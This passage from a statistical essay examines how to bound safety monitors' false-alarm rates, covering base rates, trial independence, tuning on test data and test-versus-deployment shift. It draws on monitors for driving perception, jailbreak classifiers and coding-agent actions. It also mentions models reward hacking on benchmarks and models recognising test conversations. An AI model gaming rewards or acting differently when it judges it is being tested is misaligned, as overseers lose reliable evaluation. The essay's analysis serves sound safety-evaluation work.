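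False alarms do more harm when the monitor controls a vehicle. A needless switch to a backup detector may have almost no effect, and a needless reduction in speed causes a slight delay, but a needless emergency stop on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision. Yang and Wang warn that such "nuisance activations" also erode trust. Drivers who stop trusting a monitor may switch it off. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore says that a good monitor should make the system safer without making it less available for its normal work.

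### How many alarms are real

When an alarm sounds, the operator wants to know how likely it is that something is wrong. To calculate this from the detection and false-positive rates, the operator also needs the base rate, which is the share of drives in which the detector fails.

Suppose the detector fails in one drive in 1,000. Of the fleet's 200,000 daily drives, 200 contain a real failure, and a monitor that detects 93.5% of failures flags 187 of them. The other 199,800 drives are normal. At a false-positive rate of 3.6%, the monitor raises a false alarm in about 7,190 of these, so only about one in 40 of the roughly 7,380 alarms is real. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, there would be about 200 false alarms, and about half of all alarms would be real.

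The general formula is an application of Bayes' rule:

share of alarms that are real = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. With a detection rate of 93.5%, it gives these results:

| Base rate of real failures | Real alarms if f = 3.6% | Real alarms if f = 0.1% | Real alarms if f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 96% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
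| 1 in 100 | 21% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5% | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 9% | 48% |

When failures are rare, better detection hardly raises the share of alarms that are correct. With one failure in 1,000 drives and a false-positive rate of 3.6%, even a monitor that detected every failure would be right in only one alarm out of 37. Halving the false-positive rate would improve this to about one in 19.

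The classic statement of this point is Axelsson's (2000) *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, which studied systems that watch computers for break-ins. It showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in their performance. For most alarms to be real, the rate must be very low, perhaps unattainably low in some cases. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the monitor's accuracy while forgetting how rare the real event is.

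Tests can encourage this fallacy, because testers deliberately make failures common. In Yang and Wang's 200 scenarios, the detector failed in at least 31. Even if the false-positive rate had been 3.6% in all the other runs, the monitor would have raised only about six false alarms alongside its 29 detections, and more than four out of five alarms would have been real. In a fleet with one failure per 1,000 drives, 39 out of 40 alarms from the same monitor would be false.

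The base rate of one failure per 1,000 drives is only an assumption, and the share of alarms that are real depends heavily on it. If the detector's "99% reliability" in nominal scenarios means that it failed in one run out of 100, the base rate in normal driving could be nearer 1%, and about one alarm in five would be real. The false-positive rate is just as uncertain. With one failure per 1,000 drives, about one alarm in five would also be real if the false-positive rate were the estimated 0.4%, and all of them would be if it were zero.

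For some monitors, the base rate is so high that false alarms hardly matter. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, tested three open-source models on three benchmarks for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by a shortcut, such as copying a known solution, instead of doing the task. It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. In the table's top row, where half the runs contain a real problem, a false-positive rate of 3.6% still leaves 96% of alarms real. If the same monitor were used on a model that seldom cheated, a much smaller share of its alarms would be real.

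### When false alarms are worth their cost

A monitor can be useful even if only one alarm in 40 is real. What matters is whether the real alarms prevent more harm than the false ones cause. If H is the average harm that a real alarm prevents and C is the average cost of a false one, the monitor does more good than harm when:

b × d × H > (1 − b) × f × C

With one failure per 1,000 drives and a monitor that detects 93.5% of failures with a false-positive rate of 3.6%, this holds if H is more than about 38 times C. When a false alarm takes a minute of a reviewer's time and a real one may save a life, H is far more than 38 times C, so a false-positive rate of 3.6% is easily low enough.

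The calculation is less favourable if the alarm stops the car. Suppose a needless motorway stop does one-tenth as much harm, on average, as a real alarm prevents. The false-positive rate must then be below 0.94%, which takes 319 clean trials to show with 95% confidence. If a needless stop does as much harm as a real alarm prevents, the rate must be below 0.094%, which takes about 3,200 clean trials. H averages over all the failures the monitor flags, many of which would have hurt nobody. Counting a case like the pedestrian behind the mailbox as a life saved would make the monitor look far more useful than it is.

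This comparison leaves out how false alarms affect the people who respond to them. If a reviewer who has seen 39 false alarms dismisses the fortieth alarm without reading it, the effective detection rate falls. In this example, the false-positive rate must be below 0.094% for at least half of the alarms to be real, and below about 0.01% for 90% of them to be real. Testers would need about 29,000 clean trials to show the lower rate.

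### Published rates for language-model monitors

Language model developers have begun to publish such figures, but the figures count different things. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check users' messages to the language model Claude and its replies, and block content on subjects Anthropic has restricted. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a version designed to block information about chemical weapons. On real traffic from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 38 extra refusals per 10,000 cases. In automated tests with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), the system refused more than 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers.

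The increase of 0.38 points only approximates a false-positive rate, because it includes any dangerous requests that the classifiers rightly blocked and leaves out false alarms on requests that Claude would have refused anyway. Since very few users ask for help with chemical weapons, most of the extra refusals were probably false alarms. The increase is also an observed difference, while the pedestrian monitor's 3.6% is an upper limit, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

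If one request in 100,000 were a real attempt to obtain such information, and the classifiers caught 95% of these attempts, only about one in 400 blocked requests would be a real attempt. That may be acceptable, because a false alarm denies a user an answer, while a missed attempt could help someone make a weapon. But Sharma and colleagues say classifiers need a low false-positive rate to be practical, since refusals frustrate legitimate users.

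The best-known result for these classifiers comes from an earlier prototype than the version measured at 0.38 points. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find a universal jailbreak for the prototype, one that works on nearly all dangerous questions in a field, and none succeeded. Sharma and colleagues had built the prototype for robustness, and it refused substantially more requests than the later version.

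Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, counts single actions instead. Its Watcher Live monitor checks coding agents' tool calls, such as commands to run a program or change a file, and can block them. According to *Announcing Watcher Live*, the default version flagged 92.9% of high-severity failures in a test dataset and blocked no benign calls. A cheaper "Lite" version flagged 88.4%, with a false-positive rate below 1%.

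A false-positive rate just below 1% per call may be too high for a long-running agent. If a session contains 100 benign calls and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block could be as high as 63%. The default version raised no false alarms in the dataset. But if the dataset contained only 300 benign calls, the upper limit on the default version's false-positive rate would also be 1%, and the data would not show that it raises fewer false alarms than the Lite version.

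### How low a rate testing can show

Engineers of safety-critical systems have long had to decide how much failure-free experience is enough. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, defines four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce a table from one of its annexes, which offers guidance for software that already exists and is not binding. At 95% confidence, the figures are:

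| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Demands without failure | Dangerous failures per million hours | Hours without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 300 | 1 to 10 | 3 million |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 3,000 | 0.1 to 1 | 30 million |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 30,000 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 300 million |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 300,000 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 3 billion |

These numbers come from applying the rule of three to the lowest rate in each band. For level 1, 3 ÷ 300 gives 1%. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so each test must be about 50% longer.

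The columns for demands apply to systems that have to act only occasionally. For a safety monitor, a demand is a real failure that it should flag, and missing one is a failure on demand. Yang and Wang's monitor missed 2 of 31, so it would not have met the requirement for level 1. False alarms fit better in the columns for hours, but only if the protective step is itself dangerous. If every drive lasts an hour, a false-positive rate of 3.6% means 36,000 false alarms per million hours. Even if only one needless stop in 1,000 endangered anyone, there would be 36 dangerous failures per million hours, which is too many for level 1.

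A fleet making 200,000 one-hour drives a day would reach the 3 million hours for level 1 in 15 days, but would need 41 years for level 4. Few developers would leave a monitor unchanged for that long, and Daniels and Tudor say developers must restart the count whenever they change the software, unless they can justify why the change does not affect the earlier results.

Daniels and Tudor also reject the basic method for most software, because it assumes that the probability of failure is the same in every run. They describe a program whose counter returns to zero after 65,535, which makes the program give a wrong result. It would run correctly 65,535 times, more than twice the number of demands in the table for level 3, and fail on the next run. Defenders of the method reply that probability is still the right tool, because software fails only in particular circumstances and nobody knows when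 these will arise. That reply works if the trials reproduce the circumstances of use, including how long the program runs without a restart. A test that restarts the monitor before every drive would never reveal a counter fault like this one.

The strictest targets require too many hours of testing to be practical, even if all the assumptions hold. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems such as aircraft controls, for which the permitted probability of failure has traditionally been between 10^-7 and 10^-9 for a mission of one to ten hours. A system with a 10^-9 probability of failure in a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait about 114,000 years for the first failure with ten copies running side by side, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. To show with 95%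 confidence that the failure rate is this low, they would have to run the copies for about three times as long without any failure.

Butler and Finelli found that repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement would still take too long. For one experimental program, their model predicted that developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years.

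Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive few inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their 10^-9 target is over a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 16 days for one that receives one input a month. Some monitors resemble systems with few inputs, since a monitor may make one decision per conversation and developers can replay stored conversations quickly. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also determine whether each answer was correct, which often takes longer than running the test.

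Many monitors do not need a false-positive rate anywhere near 10^-9. Rushby considers it feasible to measure failure rates down to about 10^-4, or 0.01%, by random testing, and mentions that engineers did so for a nuclear reactor's protection system. If one drive in 1,000 had a real failure, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 10^-4 that detected 93.5% of failures would be right in 90% of its alarms. Testers need about 30,000 clean trials to show a rate that low. If a person spends one minute judging each trial, that takes 500 hours, or about three months for one reviewer. A simulator that records whether anything was wrong could judge the trials much faster.

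However, Rushby requires testers to select each kind of case with exactly the probability it has in real operation. They could easily collect 30,000 frames from a single hour on a sunny road, but these would provide very little evidence of how the monitor would perform over 30,000 drives.

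## When do trials count as separate evidence?

Whole drives, like the frames from one sunny hour, can be too similar to count as separate evidence. The 3.6% limit for the pedestrian monitor assumes 100 independent runs. Whether real trials are independent depends on how the testers produced them and on what the testers did before and after counting.

### A drive or a thousand frames

Suppose a monitor stays silent through 1,000 frames of a single drive, or 100 seconds at ten frames a second. The one-sided 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate is 0.3% per frame if testers count every frame as a trial, but 95% per drive if they count the drive as one trial. The second bound is so high because even a monitor that raised a false alarm in nine drives out of ten would stay silent through one drive in ten. The 1,000 frames are good evidence only about the street and lighting conditions of that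 drive.

A trial should be something that testers can repeat from a fresh start. Kaur applies this to experts who try to provoke harmful output from a language model. An expert who sends 100 prompts, choosing each one based on the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial must start over with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the statistics in their own favour by counting each prompt as a separate trial.

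*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) counts everything from start-up to shut-down as one trial for software that runs continuously. It describes a developer who brings an assessor logs of about 100 million failure-free hours from an operating system and expects the total to be enough to qualify for a safety level. But the hours are not trials, and even a restart may not make the next run independent. The Linux kernel, for example, leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to use as a source of random numbers, so some data from the previous run survives.

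Testers must also count the alarms in the same unit as the trials. *Veritas-RPM* (2026) tests software that filters out false alerts from remote patient monitoring. It uses 98 patient cases as its trials, and a case counts as a wrong escalation if the software escalates any time slice within it. Kaur found a less clear count in the published description of Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. The description reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, but the evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The rate per prompt has a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. The description does not give the number of harmful responses, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which matters more to users.

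Rates per rule and per action can differ as much as rates per frame and per drive. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested AI models that check each action a coding agent proposes against a list of rules, such as a rule against permanently deleting data. With one-sentence rules, one model, Jev 1.14, wrongly reported a match for 2.5% of the rules that did not apply. It would have interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions, because it checked each action against 23 rules and a single wrong match was enough to interrupt it. Beno advises developers to measure interruptions per action.

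### A hundred scenarios from ten templates

Programs that generate test drives often start from a few templates, such as a pedestrian crossing at a junction, and vary the speeds, clothing and traffic. A monitor that stays silent in one drive from a template will probably stay silent in the others. Yang and Wang do not say whether their program used templates, but suppose it used ten, with ten drives from each.

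Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to work by Kish in 1965. It is the variance of an estimate from grouped data, divided by the variance that the same number of independent observations would give. For groups of equal size, it is approximately:

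design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of trials in each group, and r is the correlation between results in the same group. When r is 0, results from the same template are no more alike than results from different templates, and when r is 1, all results from a template are the same. The effective sample size is the total number of trials divided by the design effect.

With ten scenarios per template and a correlation of 0.1 within each template, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 100 scenarios then provide about as much evidence as 53 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 3.6% to roughly 6.7%. With complete correlation, they provide only as much evidence as ten, and the limit is 31%.

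Correlations in published tests cover much of this range. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts from language models. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were worth about 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests how well language models recommend repairs for industrial machines, using an average of about 45 questions generated from each maintenance rule. The correlations within a rule were between 0.87 and 0.91, so several thousand questions were worth only about 130 independent ones, hardly more than one per rule. Accounting for this correlation raised the margin of error at 75% accuracy from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

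If all 100 results are the same, testers cannot calculate the correlation, r, from them and have to get it from somewhere else. An earlier version of the monitor that raised some false alarms might provide an estimate. The correlation between the scores behind the alarms may be a poor substitute, because *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) shows that it can differ from the correlation between threshold crossings. In one of the paper's experiments, the same 1,000 rows of data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile.

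Even with the right correlation, the calculation is only a rough guide. The design effect corrects a variance, which describes how widely an estimate would scatter over many tests. The limit after a clean test depends instead on the probability of seeing no false alarms, which the correlation alone does not determine. Kaur therefore advises against putting the effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. Testers should report both the exact interval for the actual count and an interval from a model of the dependence.

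One such model is the beta-binomial. It gives every template its own false-alarm rate and assumes that these rates vary around the overall rate according to a beta distribution, whose spread depends on r. For ten templates with ten clean scenarios each, the two methods give these upper limits:

| Correlation within a template | Effective number of trials | Limit from the effective number | Limit from the beta-binomial model |
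|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.1 | 53 | 6.7% | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 18% | 12% |
| 1 | 10 | 31% | 31% |

The rough method is too cautious here, but the model also relies on an assumption about how the rates vary. If instead about one template in 240 sets off the monitor every time and all the others share a single low rate, the correlation can still be 0.1, but the limit is about 4.0%.

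Testers who do not trust any estimate of the correlation can count templates instead of scenarios. If the ten templates are a random sample, the limit of 31% holds no matter how similar the scenarios within each template are. Testers need more templates to lower this limit. Generating more scenarios from the same ten soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.1, ten templates are worth at most 100 independent trials, however many scenarios testers generate from them.

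### Resampling whole families

When a test produces some false alarms, testers can resample whole groups of related cases instead of choosing a correlation. A computer draws groups at random from the test data, with replacement, until it has as many as the original test. It calculates the false alarm rate, repeats the procedure thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the rates as the 95% confidence interval. Related cases stay together, so the interval reflects their similarity.

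Beno used this method for the coding-agent monitors. The test set had 1,108 proposed actions in 44 families, each built from one scenario, such as cleaning up a repository or deploying a program. When Beno added examples and counterexamples to the rules, Jev 1.14 interrupted 12 of 252 harmless actions instead of 77, a fall of 25.8 percentage points. Resampling the families 2,000 times gave a 95% interval of 13.2 to 40.8 points. A standard calculation that treated all the actions as unrelated would have given roughly 20 to 32 points. Both intervals support a real improvement, but treating the actions as unrelated would have made its size seem much more certain than it was.

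Grouping trials does not always change the conclusion. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors for robots on many variants of ten basic tasks. Its main analysis resampled single episodes, and resampling whole tasks instead led to the same conclusion about whether the monitors were worth acting on. This check is weak because ten groups are few for this method.

Grouping can make a comparison of two monitors more precise when testers run both on the same scenarios, because a difficult scenario is difficult for both and its effect partly cancels out. *Who Gets Named* makes the same point about language models tested on the same prompts, where correcting for grouping would make the comparison look less precise than it is.

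Resampling fails when a test has no false alarms. Every resample also has none, so the interval runs from zero to zero. Testers then have to count groups or model the dependence between trials. Some of these models are Bayesian, such as the one in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022).

### Thresholds tuned on the test data

Even 100 unrelated scenarios cannot support the 3.6% limit if engineers used them to adjust the monitor. The formula assumes that a poor monitor would raise no alarms only by luck, but it could also raise none because engineers kept changing the settings until the alarms stopped.

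Suppose a team tries 100 settings, each with a true false-positive rate of 5%, and the settings raise false alarms independently of one another. A single setting has a 0.6% chance of completing 100 drives without a false alarm, but the chance that at least one of the 100 settings does so is 45%. The team would choose that setting and report a rate of at most 3.6%. The effect is usually smaller in practice, because similar settings tend to raise false alarms in the same drives. If the team adjusts only one threshold, a different calculation can account for the tuning. The ordinary interval does not account for it, so it no longer provides 95% confidence.

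Yang and Wang tuned their monitor on both nominal and difficult data and do not describe a separate test set. The tuning does not affect the interval if they used other scenarios, but the interval is invalid if they tuned on any of the 100 nominal scenarios they later counted. They could resolve this easily by freezing the monitor and testing it on another 100 newly generated scenarios.

The same applies to repairs. With the extra rule that Yang and Wang proposed for mislabelled pedestrians, the monitor might detect all 31 failures in a retest, but two of those are the cases that prompted the rule. The new rule could also cause false alarms, so the count of zero false alarms in the nominal runs would not apply to the revised monitor.

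A monitor's false alarm rate can differ greatly between the data used for tuning and new data. In *RESCUE*, developers had set one monitor's threshold to give false alarms in 5% of validation episodes, but its average false alarm rate in the evaluation was 26.5%. Tuning may not be the only reason, since the evaluation episodes could also have differed in kind from the validation episodes.

Beno took several precautions against tuning on the test data. He fixed the alarm threshold before the tests and assigned each family of similar cases entirely to development or to the final test, so that no near-copy of a development case could appear in the test set. He also recorded a hash of the test set, a digital fingerprint that exposes any later change. But Beno acknowledges reusing the test set after seeing results. The AI models that wrote the examples for the rules had not seen the test cases,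 but Beno requested the examples after learning how the monitors had performed on each rule.

To check the findings, Beno wrote 16 new families. In these, the examples reduced Jev 1.14's interruptions from 15 to 4 out of 60 harmless actions, a fall of 18.3 percentage points (interval 6.9 to 31.3). This is good evidence that the improvement extends beyond the original families. The test was not entirely fresh, because Beno had already used the new families in an earlier comparison.

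### Testing until the result is clean

Testers can also get a clean result by repeating the test. A monitor with a true false-positive rate of 4% has a 1.7% chance of completing 100 drives without a false alarm. If testers start again with new scenarios after every failed test, up to a limit of ten attempts, the chance of getting a clean test rises to 16%.

If the team keeps testing until it sees 100 silent drives in a row, the monitor is certain to pass eventually. At a false-alarm rate of 4%, this takes about 1,460 drives on average, with about 58 false alarms. Someone who saw only the last 100 drives would conclude that the rate is probably at most 3.6%, while the full record would show the true rate of about 4%.

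Daniels and Tudor hold that the test must restart after any failure. They point out that 10,000 hours without a failure are much better evidence than 10,000 hours in which engineers found and repaired ten faults, although no known faults remain in either case. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* is equally strict and treats a single failure as invalidating the positive conclusion.

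That is right for a plan that permits no failures, but the drives still count as evidence after a false alarm if the engineers don't change the monitor. One false alarm in 100 independent drives gives a two-sided 95% interval for the false-alarm rate with an upper end of 5.4%. The team can report that limit, or continue testing if its plan allowed for a false alarm from the start.

If the engineers change the monitor and restart the count, they need new scenarios. They should also report how many versions they tested, because a team that tries ten poor versions has ten chances to pass one by luck. Ladkin and Littlewood refer engineers to a 1997 paper by Littlewood and Wright, which gives rules for when to stop such a test. Testers also need a fixed rule for discarding runs. For example, if they discard drives in which the simulator froze, they must discard all of them, whether or not the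 monitor raised an alarm.

### Can a deterministic monitor have a false-positive rate?

All these calculations treat a false alarm as a chance event. But the pedestrian monitor is an ordinary program, so it gives the same answer whenever it starts in the same state and receives the same frames. Daniels and Tudor argue that statistical methods borrowed from hardware do not suit software, which does not wear out. One of their examples is the program whose counter fails after 65,535 runs.

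In another of their examples, a program cannot handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by 28 February 2020. Its users would have great confidence in it, but it would fail the next day.

Ladkin and Littlewood accept that software is deterministic. In their model, a program either always succeeds or always fails on a given input, and the randomness comes from which inputs arrive. The probability of failure is the total probability of the inputs on which the program fails. Suppose the detector always mistakes a certain kind of signpost for a person, causing the pedestrian monitor to raise a false alarm, and one drive in 200 passes such a signpost. The false-positive rate is then 0.5%, although nothing in the monitor is random.

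Littlewood and Tudor argued about this on a mailing list for safety engineers. Tudor agreed that the environment was almost certainly random, but insisted that software was not and so had no "reliability". In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Littlewood (2015) suggested speaking of "the reliability of a (software, environment) pair". This wording meets most of Tudor's objection, because the failure rate is no longer a property of the program alone.

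The example of the counter depends on what counts as one trial. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, objects that Daniels and Tudor never define a trial or its starting state. Earlier trials cannot affect later ones if every trial starts with the counter at zero, but if the counter carries over, the trials are not independent and the formula does not apply to them.

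The leap-year example is a sampling problem because the date is one of the program's inputs and the test included no leap day. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call this a textbook mistake. It is also an extreme case of grouping, because all the test hours, however many there were, came from a single stretch of the calendar. Testers could have found the fault quickly by setting the clock to 29 February.

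However, they would have had to know that the date mattered. Daniels and Tudor are more convincing when they warn that engineers find it very hard to identify everything in the environment that affects a program. Ladkin and Littlewood themselves describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The earlier trials had all run without GPS jamming, and nobody had thought to vary that condition. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

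Monitors that run on another company's servers can also have hidden conditions of this kind. Beno sent identical requests to two of the models two weeks apart, and the share of hazards they detected changed by 2.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Resampling the families cannot reveal such a change if all the trials took place in the same week.

Daniels and Tudor accept that assuming a constant probability might be justified for a simple safety interlock with no memory. Littlewood and Strigini consider the assumption reasonable for many more systems, though not for all. They cite nuclear reactor protection, where the system may have to act only once a year, so one outcome is unlikely to affect the next. The main software-based protection system at the British reactor Sizewell B was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, and engineers eventually used statistical testing to show with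 high confidence that it met this requirement.

The pedestrian monitor has a memory. Its rule covers many frames, so its code keeps recent results in a buffer, and its response to one frame depends on earlier frames. Ladkin and Littlewood handle such cases by treating everything between two resets as a single input. Their example is a monitor that must store earlier temperature readings to calculate how fast the temperature is rising. For the pedestrian monitor, the single input would be a whole drive, if the monitor starts every drive with an empty memory.

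Daniels and Tudor also object that running a million copies of a program for an hour each does not show that one copy will run for two hours. Ladkin replies that a million trials on one copy and one trial on each of a million copies are the same, or very nearly the same, in every relevant respect. That is true if the program resets before each trial, but not if a car's monitor runs for a week without resetting.

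Running the same 100 scenarios again on a deterministic monitor would give the same results even if the monitor failed on half of all other drives, so it would add no evidence about those drives. The evidence has to come from new scenarios that testers draw at random. If engineers had chosen all 100 by hand, the 3.6% would not be a limit on any definite probability. If Yang and Wang's program drew its scenarios independently and at random, the limit applies to the share of the program's possible nominal drives that would set off a false alarm. The same monitor could have a different false-alarm rate on drives from a program that placed more signposts beside the road.

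## Do results from test scenarios carry over to deployment?

Yang and Wang's limit of 3.6% applies to drives their program generates, but a car owner needs a limit for real streets. The test distribution is the mix of situations testers draw their trials from, and the deployment distribution is the mix the monitor meets in use. A clean result gives an upper limit for the false-positive rate on the test distribution only.

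### A clean test alone sets no limit for deployment

Kaur proves in a few lines that a test result by itself cannot rule out a false alarm rate close to 100% in deployment. A monitor might raise a false alarm in one set of situations and stay silent in all others. Those situations could be so rare in the test distribution that testers practically never meet one, yet make up almost all of the deployment distribution. The monitor would then pass the test with the same result as a perfect monitor, but raise a false alarm nearly every time in use.

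For example, suppose the pedestrian detector's confidence fluctuates whenever snow covers the road, and the program never generates snow. The monitor would raise no false alarms in 100 simulated drives or in 100 million, but in a northern Norwegian town in January it would raise one on almost every trip past a pedestrian.

Most engineers would think such an extreme difference unlikely, and they would usually be right, but they would be relying on what they know about cars and weather, not on the 100 drives. Kaur compares this with surrogate endpoints in medicine, where researchers measure something convenient, such as a laboratory value, instead of the outcome that matters, such as survival. The laboratory value supports a claim about survival only if it predicts survival in the patients who will take the drug.

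### What an assumption about the difference is worth

To apply test results to deployment, developers have to assume something about how much the distributions of drives in testing and in deployment differ. Both distributions here include only drives in which nothing is wrong.

Suppose 95% of real drives follow the same mix as the test drives, and the other 5% are of kinds that the program never generates, such as drives in snow. The test gives no information about these 5%, so the worst case is a false alarm in every one of them. The limit for deployment is then:

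0.05 + 0.95 × 0.036 = 0.084

The worst case is pessimistic. If the monitor raised a false alarm in only 10% of the untested drives, the limit would be 3.9%, but evidence for the 10% figure would have to come from outside the test.

A developer may instead believe that the program generates every kind of situation, but in the wrong proportions. If no situation is more than three times as common in use as in the test, the false alarm rate in use is at most three times the rate in the test. The limit is then 3 × 3.62%, or 10.9%. About 300 clean drives would bring it back to 3.6%.

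Statisticians also use a more general measure, the total variation distance d, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of situations. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If it rains in 10% of test drives and 25% of real ones, d is at least 0.15. The situations that cause false alarms are also a set, so they can be at most d more probable in deployment than in the test. The limit for deployment is therefore 3.6% plus d.

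| Assumption | Limit after 100 clean trials | After 1,000 | After unlimited trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two distributions are the same | 3.6% | 0.37% | 0% |
| 5% of real drives are of untested kinds | 8.4% | 5.3% | 5% |
| No situation is more than three times as common in use | 10.9% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Total variation distance is 0.05 | 8.6% | 5.4% | 5% |
| No assumption | 100% | 100% | 100% |

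If 5% of real drives are of kinds the test program leaves out, 900 more drives from that program lower the upper limit on the monitor's failure rate by about three percentage points, and no number of them can bring it below 5%. The developer would gain more by adding a missing condition, such as snow, than by running the same program longer.

### Why the difference is hard to measure

An engineer who relies on the 5%, the factor of three or the distance d has to justify it. The 5%, the assumed share of real drives in untested conditions, is the easiest to check. The engineer can list the tested conditions and then examine randomly chosen real drives. If 59 such drives all fall within the tested conditions, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of real drives fall outside them. Either this limit or the 3.62% figure, which has 97.5% confidence, could be wrong, so the confidence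 in the 8.4% total is at least 92.5%. The check also covers only the conditions that the engineer thought to list, and nobody had thought of GPS jamming in the case described earlier.

Justifying the factor of three requires much more knowledge, because it has to hold for every situation that could cause a false alarm, including very rare ones. If roadworks at night occur in 0.1% of test drives and 1% of real drives, the assumption is false. But 100 test drives would have a 90% chance of including no roadworks at night, so the testers would probably have nothing to compare with real drives.

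Samples can easily show that the total variation distance is large, but hardly ever that it is small. One set of situations whose frequency differs greatly between tests and real use is enough to prove a large distance. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) provides such a set, the conversations that a language model judged to be tests. The model put 98.9% to 100% of conversations from several traditional safety and ability tests in this set, but only 5.4% of conversations from real use. The distance between these tests and real use was therefore at least about 0.93, and adding 0.93 to any limit makes the limit useless.

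A monitor can behave the same in tests and in deployment even when the distance between them is large. Anyone can tell a simulated street from a real one, so the distance between the two sets of images is close to 1. But the pedestrian monitor reads only the detector's output. If this output varies in the same way in the simulator and on the street, the false-positive rate will be the same. Developers should therefore compare the detector's outputs rather than the images. This requires recordings of real drives, and developers who have many of those can run the monitor on them instead.

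Kaur made a rough comparison of this kind for tests of language models, using AdvBench, a similar set of harmful requests called HarmBench, and 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured the similarity of the texts both by the words they contained and with a neural network that represents meaning. Prompts within each benchmark scored 0.18 and 0.19 for similarity to one another, but only about 0.055 for similarity to the real queries. The two benchmarks were about as different from each other as from real use, so a good result on both is not much stronger evidence about real use than a good result on one.

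These scores cannot be converted into any of the quantities in the table. Real queries also cover so many subjects that they may resemble one another as little as they resemble the benchmarks. Kaur points out that the collection represents ordinary use, so the benchmarks could still be close to what real attackers write. For false alarms, however, ordinary use matters most, because nearly all of it is harmless.

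### What counts as nominal

Yang and Wang's test drives are a sample of what a program generates in clear weather, although calling them "nominal" suggests that they are a sample of normal driving. Ordinary driving also includes showers, low sun and people who step out from behind parked vans. Yang and Wang partly recognise this. When they stress the detector with rain, fog, glare and hidden pedestrians to refine a rule, they keep the scenarios within the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. Evening sun, for example, is difficult for the detector but common in ordinary driving.

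Suppose one real drive in five involves difficult conditions such as rain or glare. From the 100 clear drives alone, the upper limit on the false alarm rate for all driving is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.036, or 22.9%, because every difficult drive has to be counted as a possible false alarm. Yang and Wang could have lowered this limit without running more scenarios by counting the false alarms in the 69 challenging runs without a failure. If they found none, the limit would be 5.2% for difficult conditions and 3.9% for all driving. This assumes that the challenging runs were at least as likely to cause false alarms as real drives in rain or glare.

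Testers can also make the claim empty by changing the definition of "nominal" as they go. Suppose the monitor raises a false alarm at dusk, and the testers decide that dusk is not nominal and discard the drive. They do the same when a pedestrian with an umbrella triggers another false alarm. The monitor ends up with a perfect record, but "nominal" now means "conditions in which this monitor raises no alarm", so no number of trials could contradict the claim.

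Testers should define normal conditions before the test, in terms that someone who has not seen the alarms can apply, such as "visibility above 200 metres and the sun at least 10 degrees above the horizon". They should also report what share of real drives meets the definition. If it is 60%, the operator has a limit only for those drives. Williams and colleagues similarly list what they left out of their set of ChatGPT conversations, such as business customers' traffic and conversations with attached files, and state that their rates best represent what remained.

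### Harmless requests that look harmful

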